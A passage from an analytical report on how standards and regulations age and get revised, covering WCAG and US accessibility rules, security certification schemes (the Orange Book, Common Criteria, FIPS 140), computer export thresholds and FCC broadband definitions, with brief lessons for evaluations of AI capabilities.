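The lack of a fixed text also makes disputes over conformance hard to settle. Suppose a city pays a company to build a website that conforms to HTML, and three years later they go to court over whether it did. The living text will have changed many times by then. A Review Draft would give the court a definite text, but WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* tells developers and other standards bodies to use the living text and describes the drafts as material for attorneys. W3C's endorsements could have filled this gap, but its latest Recommendation,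 dated 28 January 2021 in W3C's *HTML publication history*, endorsed a snapshot that was already a year old. *CFC* (LJWatson, 2022) records that W3C considered the next snapshot in January 2022, with some privacy concerns unresolved. W3C has not published a newer Recommendation.

Continuous updates to HTML cause fairly few problems. Most of the standard's detailed requirements fall on a few browser makers, who helped write them and can send updates to users within weeks. Old pages usually keep working, and authors aren't fined for using last year's HTML. Accessibility rules, by contrast, fall on thousands of town councils, schools and government offices, many of which have no web developer on staff.

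### Requirements that were supposed to lapse

People who cannot see a screen often use a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud. It can read text, but it can convey a photograph only if the author has supplied a description. W3C published the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, WCAG 1.0, in May 1999, with 65 checkpoints for authors.

Some of these checkpoints were workarounds for poor software. For instance, certain screen readers could not find an empty box in a form, so checkpoint 10.4 required authors to put placeholder characters in each one. W3C expected the software to improve, so it began the checkpoint with the words "Until user agents handle empty controls correctly". "User agents" are browsers and similar programs. Leo, a contributor to a mailing list run by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, counted eleven checkpoints of this kind, including ones on flickering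 screens, pop-up windows and adjacent links.

Ending a requirement when the problem it addresses disappears seems sensible, but W3C had not defined when that condition was met. Kynn Bartlett, who took part in W3C's discussions, asked in 2000 how many browsers had to improve, whether older versions counted and how long the new ones had to have been available.

W3C had a web page that tracked browser support, but according to an exchange quoted by Bartlett (2002), nobody was maintaining it by January 2002 because of a lack of resources. Almost two years later, Panchang (2003) noted that the page was exactly four years old. Web authors who wanted to know whether they could drop a workaround would have had to test many combinations of browser and screen reader themselves, which the guidelines were meant to spare them.

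People therefore disagreed about which checkpoints still applied. Leo thought there was a consensus that three of the eleven no longer did. One of the three required ordinary text links beside an image map, a picture with several clickable areas. Another contributor to the WebAIM list replied that image maps were still almost useless in normal browsers if the user had turned off images.

In 2004, W3C's working group planned tests to find out which WCAG 1.0 checkpoints it could drop. Strobbe (2006) explained that people now considered some of the conditions satisfied, but that strictly speaking nothing had been "retired", because W3C had never revised WCAG 1.0. W3C replaced the whole document in December 2008.

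NIST had made a similar mistake with DES when it promised to review the standard's adequacy without defining "adequate". A workable version of checkpoint 10.4 might have named the five most used screen readers, included a short test page and ended the requirement once all five passed it. Someone would still have needed the money and authority to run the test and announce the result.

### Testable results and separate methods

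WCAG 2.0 contains 61 success criteria, each a statement that is true or false of a page. Each criterion has a level, A, AA or AAA, and laws usually require all the criteria at levels A and AA. The criteria specify a result without mentioning HTML, so they can also apply to a PDF file or, with some interpretation, to a phone app.

The treatment of colour shows the difference between the two editions. WCAG 1.0 required "sufficient contrast" between text and background. Criterion 1.4.3 of WCAG 2.0 requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text. The ratio is

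(*L*₁ + 0.05) ÷ (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one. Relative luminance is a measure of brightness that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white.

One example is grey text on a white page, where the grey is usually given as a number from 0 to 255. For grey 119, dividing by 255 gives 0.467, and the formula's correction for the way screens display brightness converts this to ((0.467 + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4, or about 0.1845. The contrast ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.2345, or 4.48, so the text fails. Grey 118 is slightly darker and has a ratio of 4.54, so it passes. Hardly anyone could see the difference between the two greys, but two inspectors checking the same page will reach the same verdict.

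W3C explains the choice of 4.5 to 1 in a separate document. Earlier standards recommended 3 to 1 for people with normal sight, and W3C multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for the loss of contrast sensitivity that usually comes with 20/40 vision. Another document lists techniques for meeting each criterion and common ways of failing it. Neither document contains requirements, so W3C can add a technique for a new technology without the approval process for a new edition, and a web author may use a method that is not on the list.

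Some of the difficulties of the 1999 edition remained in WCAG 2.0. Criterion 1.1.1 requires an image to have a text alternative that serves "the equivalent purpose", and a person has to judge whether it does. WCAG 2.0 also requires authors to rely only on technologies that screen readers and similar programs support, but W3C deliberately did not specify how many programs must support them, which is close to the question Bartlett had asked in 2000. A fixed formula can also go out of date. The colour researcher Andrew Somers has argued that the contrast formula overstates how readable text is when the text and background are both dark.

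Later editions kept most of the criteria unchanged. WCAG 2.1 added 17 in June 2018, many of them for phones and touch screens. WCAG 2.2 added nine in October 2023 and removed one.

### Section 508

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. The Access Board, a federal agency, issued the detailed standards in December 2000, and agencies had to follow them from June 2001. Of the 16 rules for websites, 11 were based on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 1.0. The Board wrote these rules into the regulation in its own words, so a new edition of WCAG could not change them.

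The Board also dropped one of the expiry conditions when it copied from WCAG 1.0. The original rule against making the screen flicker applied only "until user agents allow users to control flickering". The Board's version prohibited flicker within a certain range of frequencies, with no expiry condition. The omission was probably wise, since flicker can cause seizures and browsers gave users little control over it. But a reader of the regulation would not have learned that W3C had meant the requirement to be temporary.

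The Board began a revision in 2006. An advisory committee reported in 2008, two drafts followed in 2010 and 2011, and a formal proposal came in 2015. The final rule appeared in January 2017 and cited WCAG 2.0. The original standards, by then 16 years old, predated the smartphone. They had separate rules for telephones, computers and software, although a modern phone combines all three. The Board reorganised the rules around what a product does.

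Agencies had to comply from January 2018. Existing material that met the old standards did not have to meet the new ones until someone altered it. W3C published WCAG 2.1 five months after the compliance date.

### The 2024 rule and its moving deadline

State and local governments come under a different law, the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Justice Department first asked the public about web rules for them in 2010, tried again in 2016, withdrew both efforts in 2017 and made a formal proposal in August 2023. The rule it adopted in April 2024 cites WCAG 2.1 at level AA, although WCAG 2.2 had come out six months earlier.

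The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed both compliance deadlines by a year, four days before the first was due. Governments with at least 50,000 residents now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028. *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Nordqvist, 2026) still gave those dates on 28 November.

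| Edition | Published | US rule based on it | Compliance date | Age of edition by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCAG 1.0 | May 1999 | Section 508 standards (2000) | June 2001 | 2 years |
| WCAG 2.0 | December 2008 | Revised Section 508 standards (2017) | January 2018 | 9 years |
| WCAG 2.1 | June 2018 | Justice Department rule (2024) | April 2027 for larger governments | almost 9 years |

The Department of Justice said it had overestimated governments' staffing and technology, including how reliably AI tools could repair inaccessible material at scale. It estimated that the delay would save about $2.8 billion over ten years but could not estimate the benefits that people with disabilities would lose. Accessibility groups had argued that a delay would penalise institutions that had prepared on time. The same problem arose when the payment-card council postponed its TLS deadline.

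The department also blamed the way the rule cites WCAG. The rule adopts the "static 2018 version", which now has a banner marking it as outdated. That version links to W3C's explanations and techniques, which W3C revised in 2025. According to the department, these linked pages "alter the requirements", so a government could be liable without fair notice.

This goes too far, because the required contrast ratio stays at 4.5 to 1 however often W3C rewrites the explanation. The department's argument is stronger for criteria that need judgement, since an inspector may well use the current explanation to decide what counts as an equivalent description. Freezing the explanations along with the criteria would solve that problem, but governments would then be following advice written for the browsers of 2018.

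WCAG 2.2 removed one criterion, 4.1.1, but the Justice Department's rule still includes it because the rule uses the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1. The criterion required authors to avoid certain coding errors, such as incomplete tags, because screen readers used to interpret a page's code themselves and could have trouble with these errors. Screen readers now rely on the browser to interpret the code, and the HTML Living Standard specifies exactly how browsers must handle such errors. In 2023 W3C therefore added a note to WCAG 2.1 that authors should treat the criterion as always satisfied in HTML, but the 2018 text has no such note. The practical harm is probably small, because the rule excuses failures with minimal effect on access, but an automated checker set to the 2018 criteria can still report these errors.

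### Why legislators fix the edition

"WCAG 2.1, 5 June 2018" is a dated reference, while "the current edition of WCAG" would be an undated one. ISO and IEC let their committees use an undated reference only when the committee cites a whole document and can accept every future change to it. A committee that cites a particular clause or table must give the edition, because a later edition may renumber it.

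Legislators have stronger reasons to specify a fixed edition. Suppose a law required the current WCAG, and W3C raised the minimum contrast ratio for level AA from 4.5:1 to 7:1, the figure it already uses for level AAA. A town website whose text had a ratio of 5:1 would become unlawful on the day of publication, even though no elected official had approved the change and the town had no time to update the site. Governments also need to know what a rule will cost. The Justice Department estimated that complying with its rule would cost about $17 billion in the first year, and it could not have made that estimate for a standard nobody had written yet.

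US federal agencies cannot write regulations that automatically adopt later revisions of an outside document, because the rules on citing such documents limit them to the edition they name. They can still let people exceed that edition's requirements. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) notes that the Justice Department keeps WCAG 2.1 as the minimum but welcomes use of WCAG 2.2. A government that meets 2.2 also satisfies the department's rule, apart from the obsolete coding criterion.

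The European Union found a quicker way to update a legal reference to a specific edition of a standard. Its 2016 directive on public-sector websites sets out the general duty to make them accessible, and the European Commission names the edition of the technical standard in a short separate decision. In December 2018, six months after W3C published WCAG 2.1, the Commission cited a European standard that already included it. Public bodies still had a fixed text, and the Commission could change it without reopening the directive. This arrangement could also suit tests of AI models, but it depends on officials issuing a new decision each time, which they may put off as easily as any other revision.

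## Security certification: the Orange Book, Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Security certification is the closest precedent for a standard on dangerous-capability evaluations, because in both cases experts test a complicated product for other people, who then decide whether to buy, release or restrict it. Like American accessibility rules, a security certificate is tied to one edition of a standard. It is also tied to one version of the product, because it covers only what a laboratory examined. The first large scheme used the Orange Book, a US government document from 1983, and later schemes inherited many of its problems.

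### Shared mainframes and secret files

In 1970 the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted to keep classified and unclassified records on one mainframe while people without security clearance were logged in. A panel of experts had just advised the Defense Department that no existing computer could do this safely, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner worked on the Air Force's early research and reviewed the Orange Book before it came out.

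The US government first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and let commercial vendors build products that met them. In August 1983 a new centre at the NSA issued the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, called the Orange Book after its cover. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers, though many of its authors thought the principles would also work for networks and databases.

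The lower classes, C1 and C2, required discretionary controls, under which the owner of a file decides who may read it. Products rated B1 or higher also needed mandatory controls, under which the system labels every file and compares the label with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result. The system also stops a program that has read a secret file from writing to an unclassified one, since a malicious program could otherwise leak the contents. The highest class, A1, required a formal mathematical check of the design.

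| Class | Name | Example suggested in 1982 | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | Any unevaluated product | None |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | RACF, an IBM security add-on | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | A modified Honeywell mainframe system | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | Multics, as the Air Force used it | 6 |
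| B3 | Security Domains | A redesign of Multics, cancelled in 1976 | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications computer | 4 |

The counts, which come from Lipner's table, include repeat evaluations of some products.

Each class combined a set of security features with a required level of assurance, meaning evidence that the features worked. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) explains that combining them helped because buyers had only a few ratings to choose from, vendors knew what to build, and evaluators gained experience with many similar products. But a vendor got no credit for useful features that its class did not mention. For example, researchers had proposed a security model better suited to ordinary businesses, but a product built around it would not have fitted the classes well.

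### How evaluators' demands grew

The 1982 draft named example products for each class, but the government removed the examples before publication. Vendors who had seen the draft still thought they knew what their products would need.

The first surprise was IBM's RACF, which the draft had listed as a candidate for C2 but the evaluators rated C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed the lower rating to a missing check that new files did not contain data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the check would slow the system too much, but a competing product, ACF2, included it and got C2 at about the same time. Lipner thinks IBM should have seen this problem from the text.

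Other requirements were much less clear. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. It was unclear, for example, whether a channel that two running programs used to exchange messages was a named object. If it was, the vendor had to add access controls and logging to it. People who had worked together for years wrote the requirement and presumably knew what they meant, but different people carried out the evaluations.

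In 1985 the evaluation staff opened an online forum to discuss such questions with vendors, and it had more than 2,500 entries by 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Documentation requirements grew in the same way. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test documents and a fairly brief account of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on extensive design documents even for these classes, saying they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. That was probably true, since vendors' documentation was often patchy or out of date. But vendors then hired people to write documents just for the evaluators, and the vendors' own developers did not use them.

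Evaluators also applied rules written for mainframes to computers that worked differently. One vendor's system included a machine that did only administrative work and ran no untrusted software. The evaluators still required that machine to isolate its security functions from untrusted programs.

The centre later set up a formal process for interpreting the text, but vendors found it opaque and one-sided. Some interpretation was unavoidable, because no standard can answer every question in advance. Keeping the examples would have helped by letting vendors and evaluators compare a new product with a familiar one. A standard that requires "adequate" elicitation from an AI model could face the same problem, and including worked examples of adequate and inadequate attempts would be an easy precaution.

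### Evaluation time and new releases

The National Research Council called the evaluation process "very time consuming". Evaluators could finish only after the vendor had built the product, so the process delayed the sale of evaluated systems.

Security ratings for Windows NT lagged behind its releases. Version 3.5 earned a C2 rating in July 1995, two months after Microsoft had released version 3.51. The rating covered only a computer with no network connection, although many customers bought NT to run networks. Version 4.0 came out in 1996 but did not receive a C2 rating that included networking until late 1999, a few months before Windows 2000 went on sale.

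The centre created the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP) to avoid evaluating every release from scratch. Specially trained analysts at the vendor examined and reported on each change, and the centre could then extend the rating to the new release. This saved work, but the Council still thought another method would handle new releases more easily.

The Council proposed that independent experts review a product's design early, before mistakes became expensive to correct. The vendor could then sell the product without waiting for a full evaluation of the finished code. Evaluators would study installed systems, and the vendor would fix flaws as people reported them. The Council accepted that early customers would get less protection, and expected cautious ones to wait.

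This trade-off is reasonable for flaws that a vendor can repair after a few incidents. It would be a bad one for a test of biological-weapons capability, because the first incident could be the disaster the test was meant to prevent.

### "C2 by '92"

The centre expected vendors to start at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the more secure systems it really wanted. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". By the end of 1990 evaluators had completed only 20 evaluations, 12 of them at C2. Three products had reached B1, and only Multics, SCOMP and one secure network product had gone higher.

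Few customers wanted the higher classes. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

Mandatory controls were also hard to work with. Schaefer describes how Pentagon staff using ADEPT-50, a late-1960s system with similar controls, kept creating files that nobody else could read. A new file took the highest classification of any file the user had opened in that session, and only people with access to all those files could open it. In a later Navy experiment with military email, a system based on mandatory controls proved almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but this weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure.

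The government lowered its target to C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed six evaluations in 1992, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Vendors mostly submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation.

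The best argument for the Orange Book is that modern operating systems commonly have the main features that C2 required, including file permissions and logs of what users do. Lipner thinks the scheme may deserve some credit for this but leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. He concludes that the scheme did more harm than good, because it led researchers and vendors to spend years on mandatory controls and documentation that few customers wanted.

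C2 probably succeeded where the higher classes failed because it required only modest additions to products that people were already buying. The government could influence what vendors added to those products, but it was too small a customer to create a market for a different kind of computer. GOSIP had run into much the same limit with OSI networking.

### Common Criteria

Only American vendors could use the NSA centre's evaluations, so European countries set up their own, and some vendors had to pay for both. At the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria, an international standard published as ISO/IEC 15408, replaced the Orange Book and the European criteria. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of how these evaluations fail, reports that more than thirty countries now recognise Common Criteria certificates. Patel used to carry out such evaluations at an accredited American laboratory.

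The vendor writes a document, the Security Target, that states which parts of the product the evaluation covers and what they are supposed to do. An accredited laboratory sets up the product according to the vendor's instructions, tests it, and looks for known weaknesses. A national authority reviews the work and issues the certificate. Under the original approach, the certificate also had an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, and higher levels required more evidence. Evaluations take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

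The certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. If a firewall's Security Target leaves log-ins to the customer's central directory, for example, the laboratory does not test them. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions an analysis of a Windows version certified at level 4. The evaluation had assumed that Windows users were well managed and not hostile, so the certificate was of little practical use to anyone who expected an attack.

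By the late 1990s independent researchers were regularly publishing flaws in commercial products. Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others", and cites a 2008 presentation at the Common Criteria's own conference. In one case, researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by making a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. In 2017 other researchers published ROCA, a flaw that let attackers work out private keys generated by certified Infineon chips, including those in Estonian identity cards.

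Janovsky and colleagues wrote software to match certified products with entries in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. It matched 88 of 1,631 active certificates and 274 of 3,725 archived ones to at least one vulnerability. The real numbers are probably higher, because the software could match only some products and smartcard makers seldom report flaws to that database. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, and the rest were already public.

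A product's assurance level had almost no correlation with its number of vulnerabilities (−0.02), but products at higher levels tended to have less severe ones (−0.28). The second result gives some support to the view that careful evaluation helps, although other differences between the products could explain it. The researchers did not compare certified products with uncertified ones, so their figures cannot confirm or refute Lipner's claim.

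Certification can also discourage repairs. When a vendor issues a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep a version with a known flaw. The Common Criteria has a procedure for extending a certificate to minor updates, but Patel says it moves much more slowly than attackers do. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 such updates that dealt with vulnerabilities. One came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. In several others, a flaw was declared outside the scope of the evaluation, and the reasoning was given in a report that the public cannot see.

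### The turn to narrower tests

The countries in the scheme eventually decided that detailed examination of design documents brought no benefit. In 2014 the American authority announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. It switched to evaluating specific features with set tests.

American evaluations now use a Protection Profile, a document that lists the requirements and tests for one type of product, such as network devices. Under a rule called exact conformance, the vendor must claim exactly what the profile requires and can choose only where the profile allows it. Every product of that type therefore faces the same tests. For example, if a vendor claims that its device supports twelve named sets of encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find that the device accepts only nine.

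This largely solves the Orange Book's problem of growing demands. The tests are public, so a vendor can run them before it pays a laboratory. Buyers can also compare products more easily, although they no longer learn that one product was examined more deeply than another.

However, the tests check requirements separately, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact. Laboratories also test most thoroughly where testing is easy. An evaluator can send any faulty message to a device acting as a server, but a device acting as a client has to start the connection itself, and many products give the evaluator little control over how it does so. The certificate does not show this difference in thoroughness.

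The search for unknown flaws is limited too. Evaluators check public sources for known weaknesses and then try to break in as an attacker with basic skills and equipment would. Patel notes that certified products tend to attract much more capable attackers. His account rests partly on one person's experience from 2019 to 2021 and does not estimate how common each failure is, but he cites published documents as evidence for many of the problems.

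Patel doubts that this approach can work for products with machine-learning components. A laboratory can test a list of encryption methods one by one, but a learned model has no comparable list of behaviours, and its developers create a new version whenever they retrain it. Results on a fixed set of tasks would be easy to compare across companies' AI models, but a model that failed every task might still have the dangerous ability.

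### Validated encryption and the queue for certificates

FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, devices or software libraries that carry out a product's encryption. Laboratories test each module, and then NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. US agencies that need encryption must use a validated module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that the government treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext".

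If the developers of a validated library fix a flaw the day after it is found, an agency that installs the fix may be running code that NIST has not yet validated, and its data then officially count as unprotected. An agency that keeps the flawed version can still comply. NIST has procedures for updating existing certificates, but attackers can exploit the flaw while an update is under way.

New methods are also slow to reach agencies. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added NIST's post-quantum methods in April 2025. Its validation certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). Companies that use OpenSSL in their products still have to build in the validated version and test it. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 module records under FIPS 140-3, the current edition of the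 standard, covered either of the two main post-quantum methods. Hurst warns that an organisation can face a deadline to adopt post-quantum methods without a validated product it can use.

Modules often spend much of this time in NIST's queue. In September 2020, just before it began accepting submissions under FIPS 140-3, NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog". The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows that it joined the public queue by June 2025, waited 250 days for its review to begin and stayed in the queue for at least 341 days. The entry for a set of Fortinet wireless access points shows at least 348 days in the queue.

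NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules on 30 November 2026, including one that had been awaiting review since August 2025. Laboratories and vendors cause some of the delays. A review cannot start until the laboratory pays a fee, and NIST often has to wait for the laboratory or vendor to answer its comments. In June 2024 NIST began issuing interim certificates for some older submissions. Interim certificates are valid for two years instead of the usual five, and NIST says that issuing them has greatly increased the number of submissions it can process.

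### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

By September 2020 NIST had also set September 2026 as the date when it would move all remaining certificates under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, to a Historical list. Agencies could then keep using the modules they covered in existing systems but could not put them into new ones. NIST stopped accepting applications for new FIPS 140-2 certificates in April 2022.

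Many replacements were not ready as the date approached. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, counted 614 certifications under FIPS 140-3. Another 285 modules were in review and 234 were still in laboratories. Cloud companies whose replacement was stuck in the queue had three options:

- They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate.
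- They could keep the old module and record it as an open vulnerability.
- They could install the new module before NIST had approved it, and record that as an open vulnerability.

FedRAMP told companies that it "cannot and will not" help them choose. Its rules required some companies to report a vulnerability because they had installed a newer module that was still awaiting approval. A security team reading a list of reported vulnerabilities therefore has to work out which are real weaknesses and which are unfinished paperwork.

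NIST's schedule still gave the same date in April 2026, and on 21 September *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that the certificates were moving to the Historical list that day. The payment-card council and the Justice Department had both postponed comparable deadlines, but NIST could hold to its date more easily because it let agencies keep their existing systems. The drawback is that old modules may stay in use for years, since the Historical list sets no date for removing them.

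FIPS 140-3 certificates are issued with an end date. The NIST certificate for the Go programming language's encryption module, for example, runs until 12 November 2031. A five-year term may be reasonable for a software library that seldom changes, but the results of an AI evaluation would probably need to expire much sooner. Shorter terms also create more work for reviewers. If a review takes about a year, a vendor with a two-year interim certificate has to submit the replacement halfway through the first one's term.

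## Numerical thresholds: export limits on computers and the definition of broadband

A law that restricts dangerous technology has to define which products it covers, and legislators often do this with a number. A customs officer can compare a computer's rated speed with a limit, even though the officer cannot judge whether the computer would help an army design missiles. The manufacturer can make the same comparison before it signs a contract.

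A numerical threshold stands in for something harder to measure, such as military usefulness. If the link between the two weakens, the threshold may cover harmless products, miss dangerous ones, or do both. The US government had to keep revising two such thresholds as technology improved: the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, and the speed at which an internet connection counted as broadband.

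### How MTOPS rated a computer

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began rating computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The formula multiplied the number of operations a processor could in theory complete each second by a factor for word length, the number of bits the processor handled at once. For a word of *w* bits the factor was 1/3 + *w*/96, which gives 1 for a 64-bit processor and 2/3 for a 32-bit one. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at three-quarters. Four 64-bit processors that each completed 1,000 million operations a second scored 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

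Exporters needed a licence for any computer above the limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Western Europe and Japan had none, while the government blocked nearly all sales to countries such as Iran and Libya. Most of the argument concerned about 50 countries in between, called tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the changes for Congress:

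| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The export limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. The limit for military buyers in tier 3 countries was lower, at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the government merged the two limits in August 2000. By then the fastest mass-market chip scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so without the increases many exporters would have needed a licence to send ordinary office computers to China.

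### The six-month wait

A defence law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If one of the designated departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress.

The licence limit had no such delay, so it could rise before the notification level did. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. A company that sold a 26,000-MTOPS server to a Chinese bank in January 2001 would have needed no licence, but would still have had to notify the government and wait for any objections.

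In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls on computers altogether, citing the lack of a meaningful measure. He kept them because provisions of the 1997 law required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

The waiting period was supposed to give Congress time to consider the President's report, which had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the analysis badly incomplete in *Export Controls* (2000). The President's August 2000 report listed only 22 military applications, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on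 machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase had just opened to civilian buyers.

The administration argued that military projects need more than hardware, and that most of the countries concerned could not put such computers to military use. The first point is sound, since simulating a nuclear explosion, for example, requires data from real tests, which few countries have. But the reports also acknowledged that Russia and China had the expertise to use fast computers to develop submarines and advanced aircraft. Officials based their claim about most other countries on a study that said it lacked the information to assess that claim.

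### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

GAO's main criticism was that the government controlled exports of single machines, but buyers could link many small ones into a cluster. By 2000 engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, also had a cluster built from such parts, although GAO does not give its speed. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

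MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out how fast data moved between the processor and memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A better formula for rating single machines could have fixed this, but it could not have stopped a buyer from linking several of them.

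Clusters were harder to run than to build, and performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems also cannot be divided among separate machines. An export limit on single computers could therefore still have been useful for any military work that involved such problems, but the President's report did not identify which applications did.

The last MTOPS increase, to 190,000, had an even weaker basis, because it relied on a forecast about products that were not yet widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification focused on the expected wide availability of servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. IT World Canada reported that the forecast had still not come true months later, when only one of ten companies GAO surveyed, Unisys, had such a machine.

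### The change of formula in 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with a formula called Adjusted Peak Performance. The United States adopted it the following April in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits, the kind of arithmetic common in scientific work. It multiplies the peak rate of each vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9, and the peak rate of any other processor by 0.3. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second.

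Suppose a processor runs at 3 billion cycles a second and completes four of these operations in each cycle. Its peak rate is 12 billion operations a second, or 0.012 teraflops. At that rate, an ordinary processor scores 0.0036 and a vector processor scores 0.0108. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* reports that the President's stated aim was to distinguish special-order supercomputers more accurately from computers that anyone could buy. The weights help by making the limit three times as strict for vector machines.

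The new formula was easier to calculate, but critics quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson objected that it replaced one measure of speed with another. Buyers could still link uncontrolled machines, and GAO found that the President's justification again did not fully meet the 1997 law's requirements. Changes also remained slow. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011.

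### Broadband: from 200 kilobits to 100 megabits

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to report regularly on whether "advanced telecommunications capability" is reaching all Americans in reasonable time. If it is not, the FCC must act to speed up construction. The law defines the capability by what users can do with it, which is to send and receive high-quality voice, data, graphics and video. The FCC has to turn this definition into a connection speed so that it can count who has the capability.

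The FCC's *Inquiry Concerning the Deployment of Advanced Telecommunications Capability to All Americans* (1999) defined broadband as more than 200 kilobits per second in both directions, about four times the speed of a telephone modem. The FCC chose this threshold because it let a user change web pages as fast as turning the pages of a book and send full-motion video. The FCC expected to raise the threshold, and wrote that people might one day consider the broadband of 1999 "to be narrowband".

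| Year | Download speed | Upload speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | over 200 kbps | over 200 kbps |
| 2010 | 4 Mbps | 1 Mbps |
| 2015 | 25 Mbps | 3 Mbps |
| 2024 | 100 Mbps | 20 Mbps |

The first increase came after 11 years and the latest after nine, although the FCC is supposed to examine the question every year. In some of the years between, it considered an increase and decided against it.

The FCC's *2024 Section 706 Report* justifies the new 100 Mbps standard partly by how households use the internet. A high-resolution video stream can need 25 Mbps, and graphics-intensive work from home can need 45 Mbps. A family with two such streams and one person doing such work would need 95 Mbps. A 100-gigabyte video game takes about nine hours to download at 25 Mbps and a little over two hours at 100 Mbps.

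The FCC also considered which speeds companies offered and customers bought. By December 2022, about 93 percent of Americans could get a download speed of 100 Mbps, and almost 68 percent of households that could get it had subscribed. Congress had set the same speeds as the FCC, 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 Mbps for uploads, in a 2021 law that funds new networks. The Benton Institute's *How the FCC Got to 100/20* (2024) calls this the obvious explanation for the FCC's choice of speeds.

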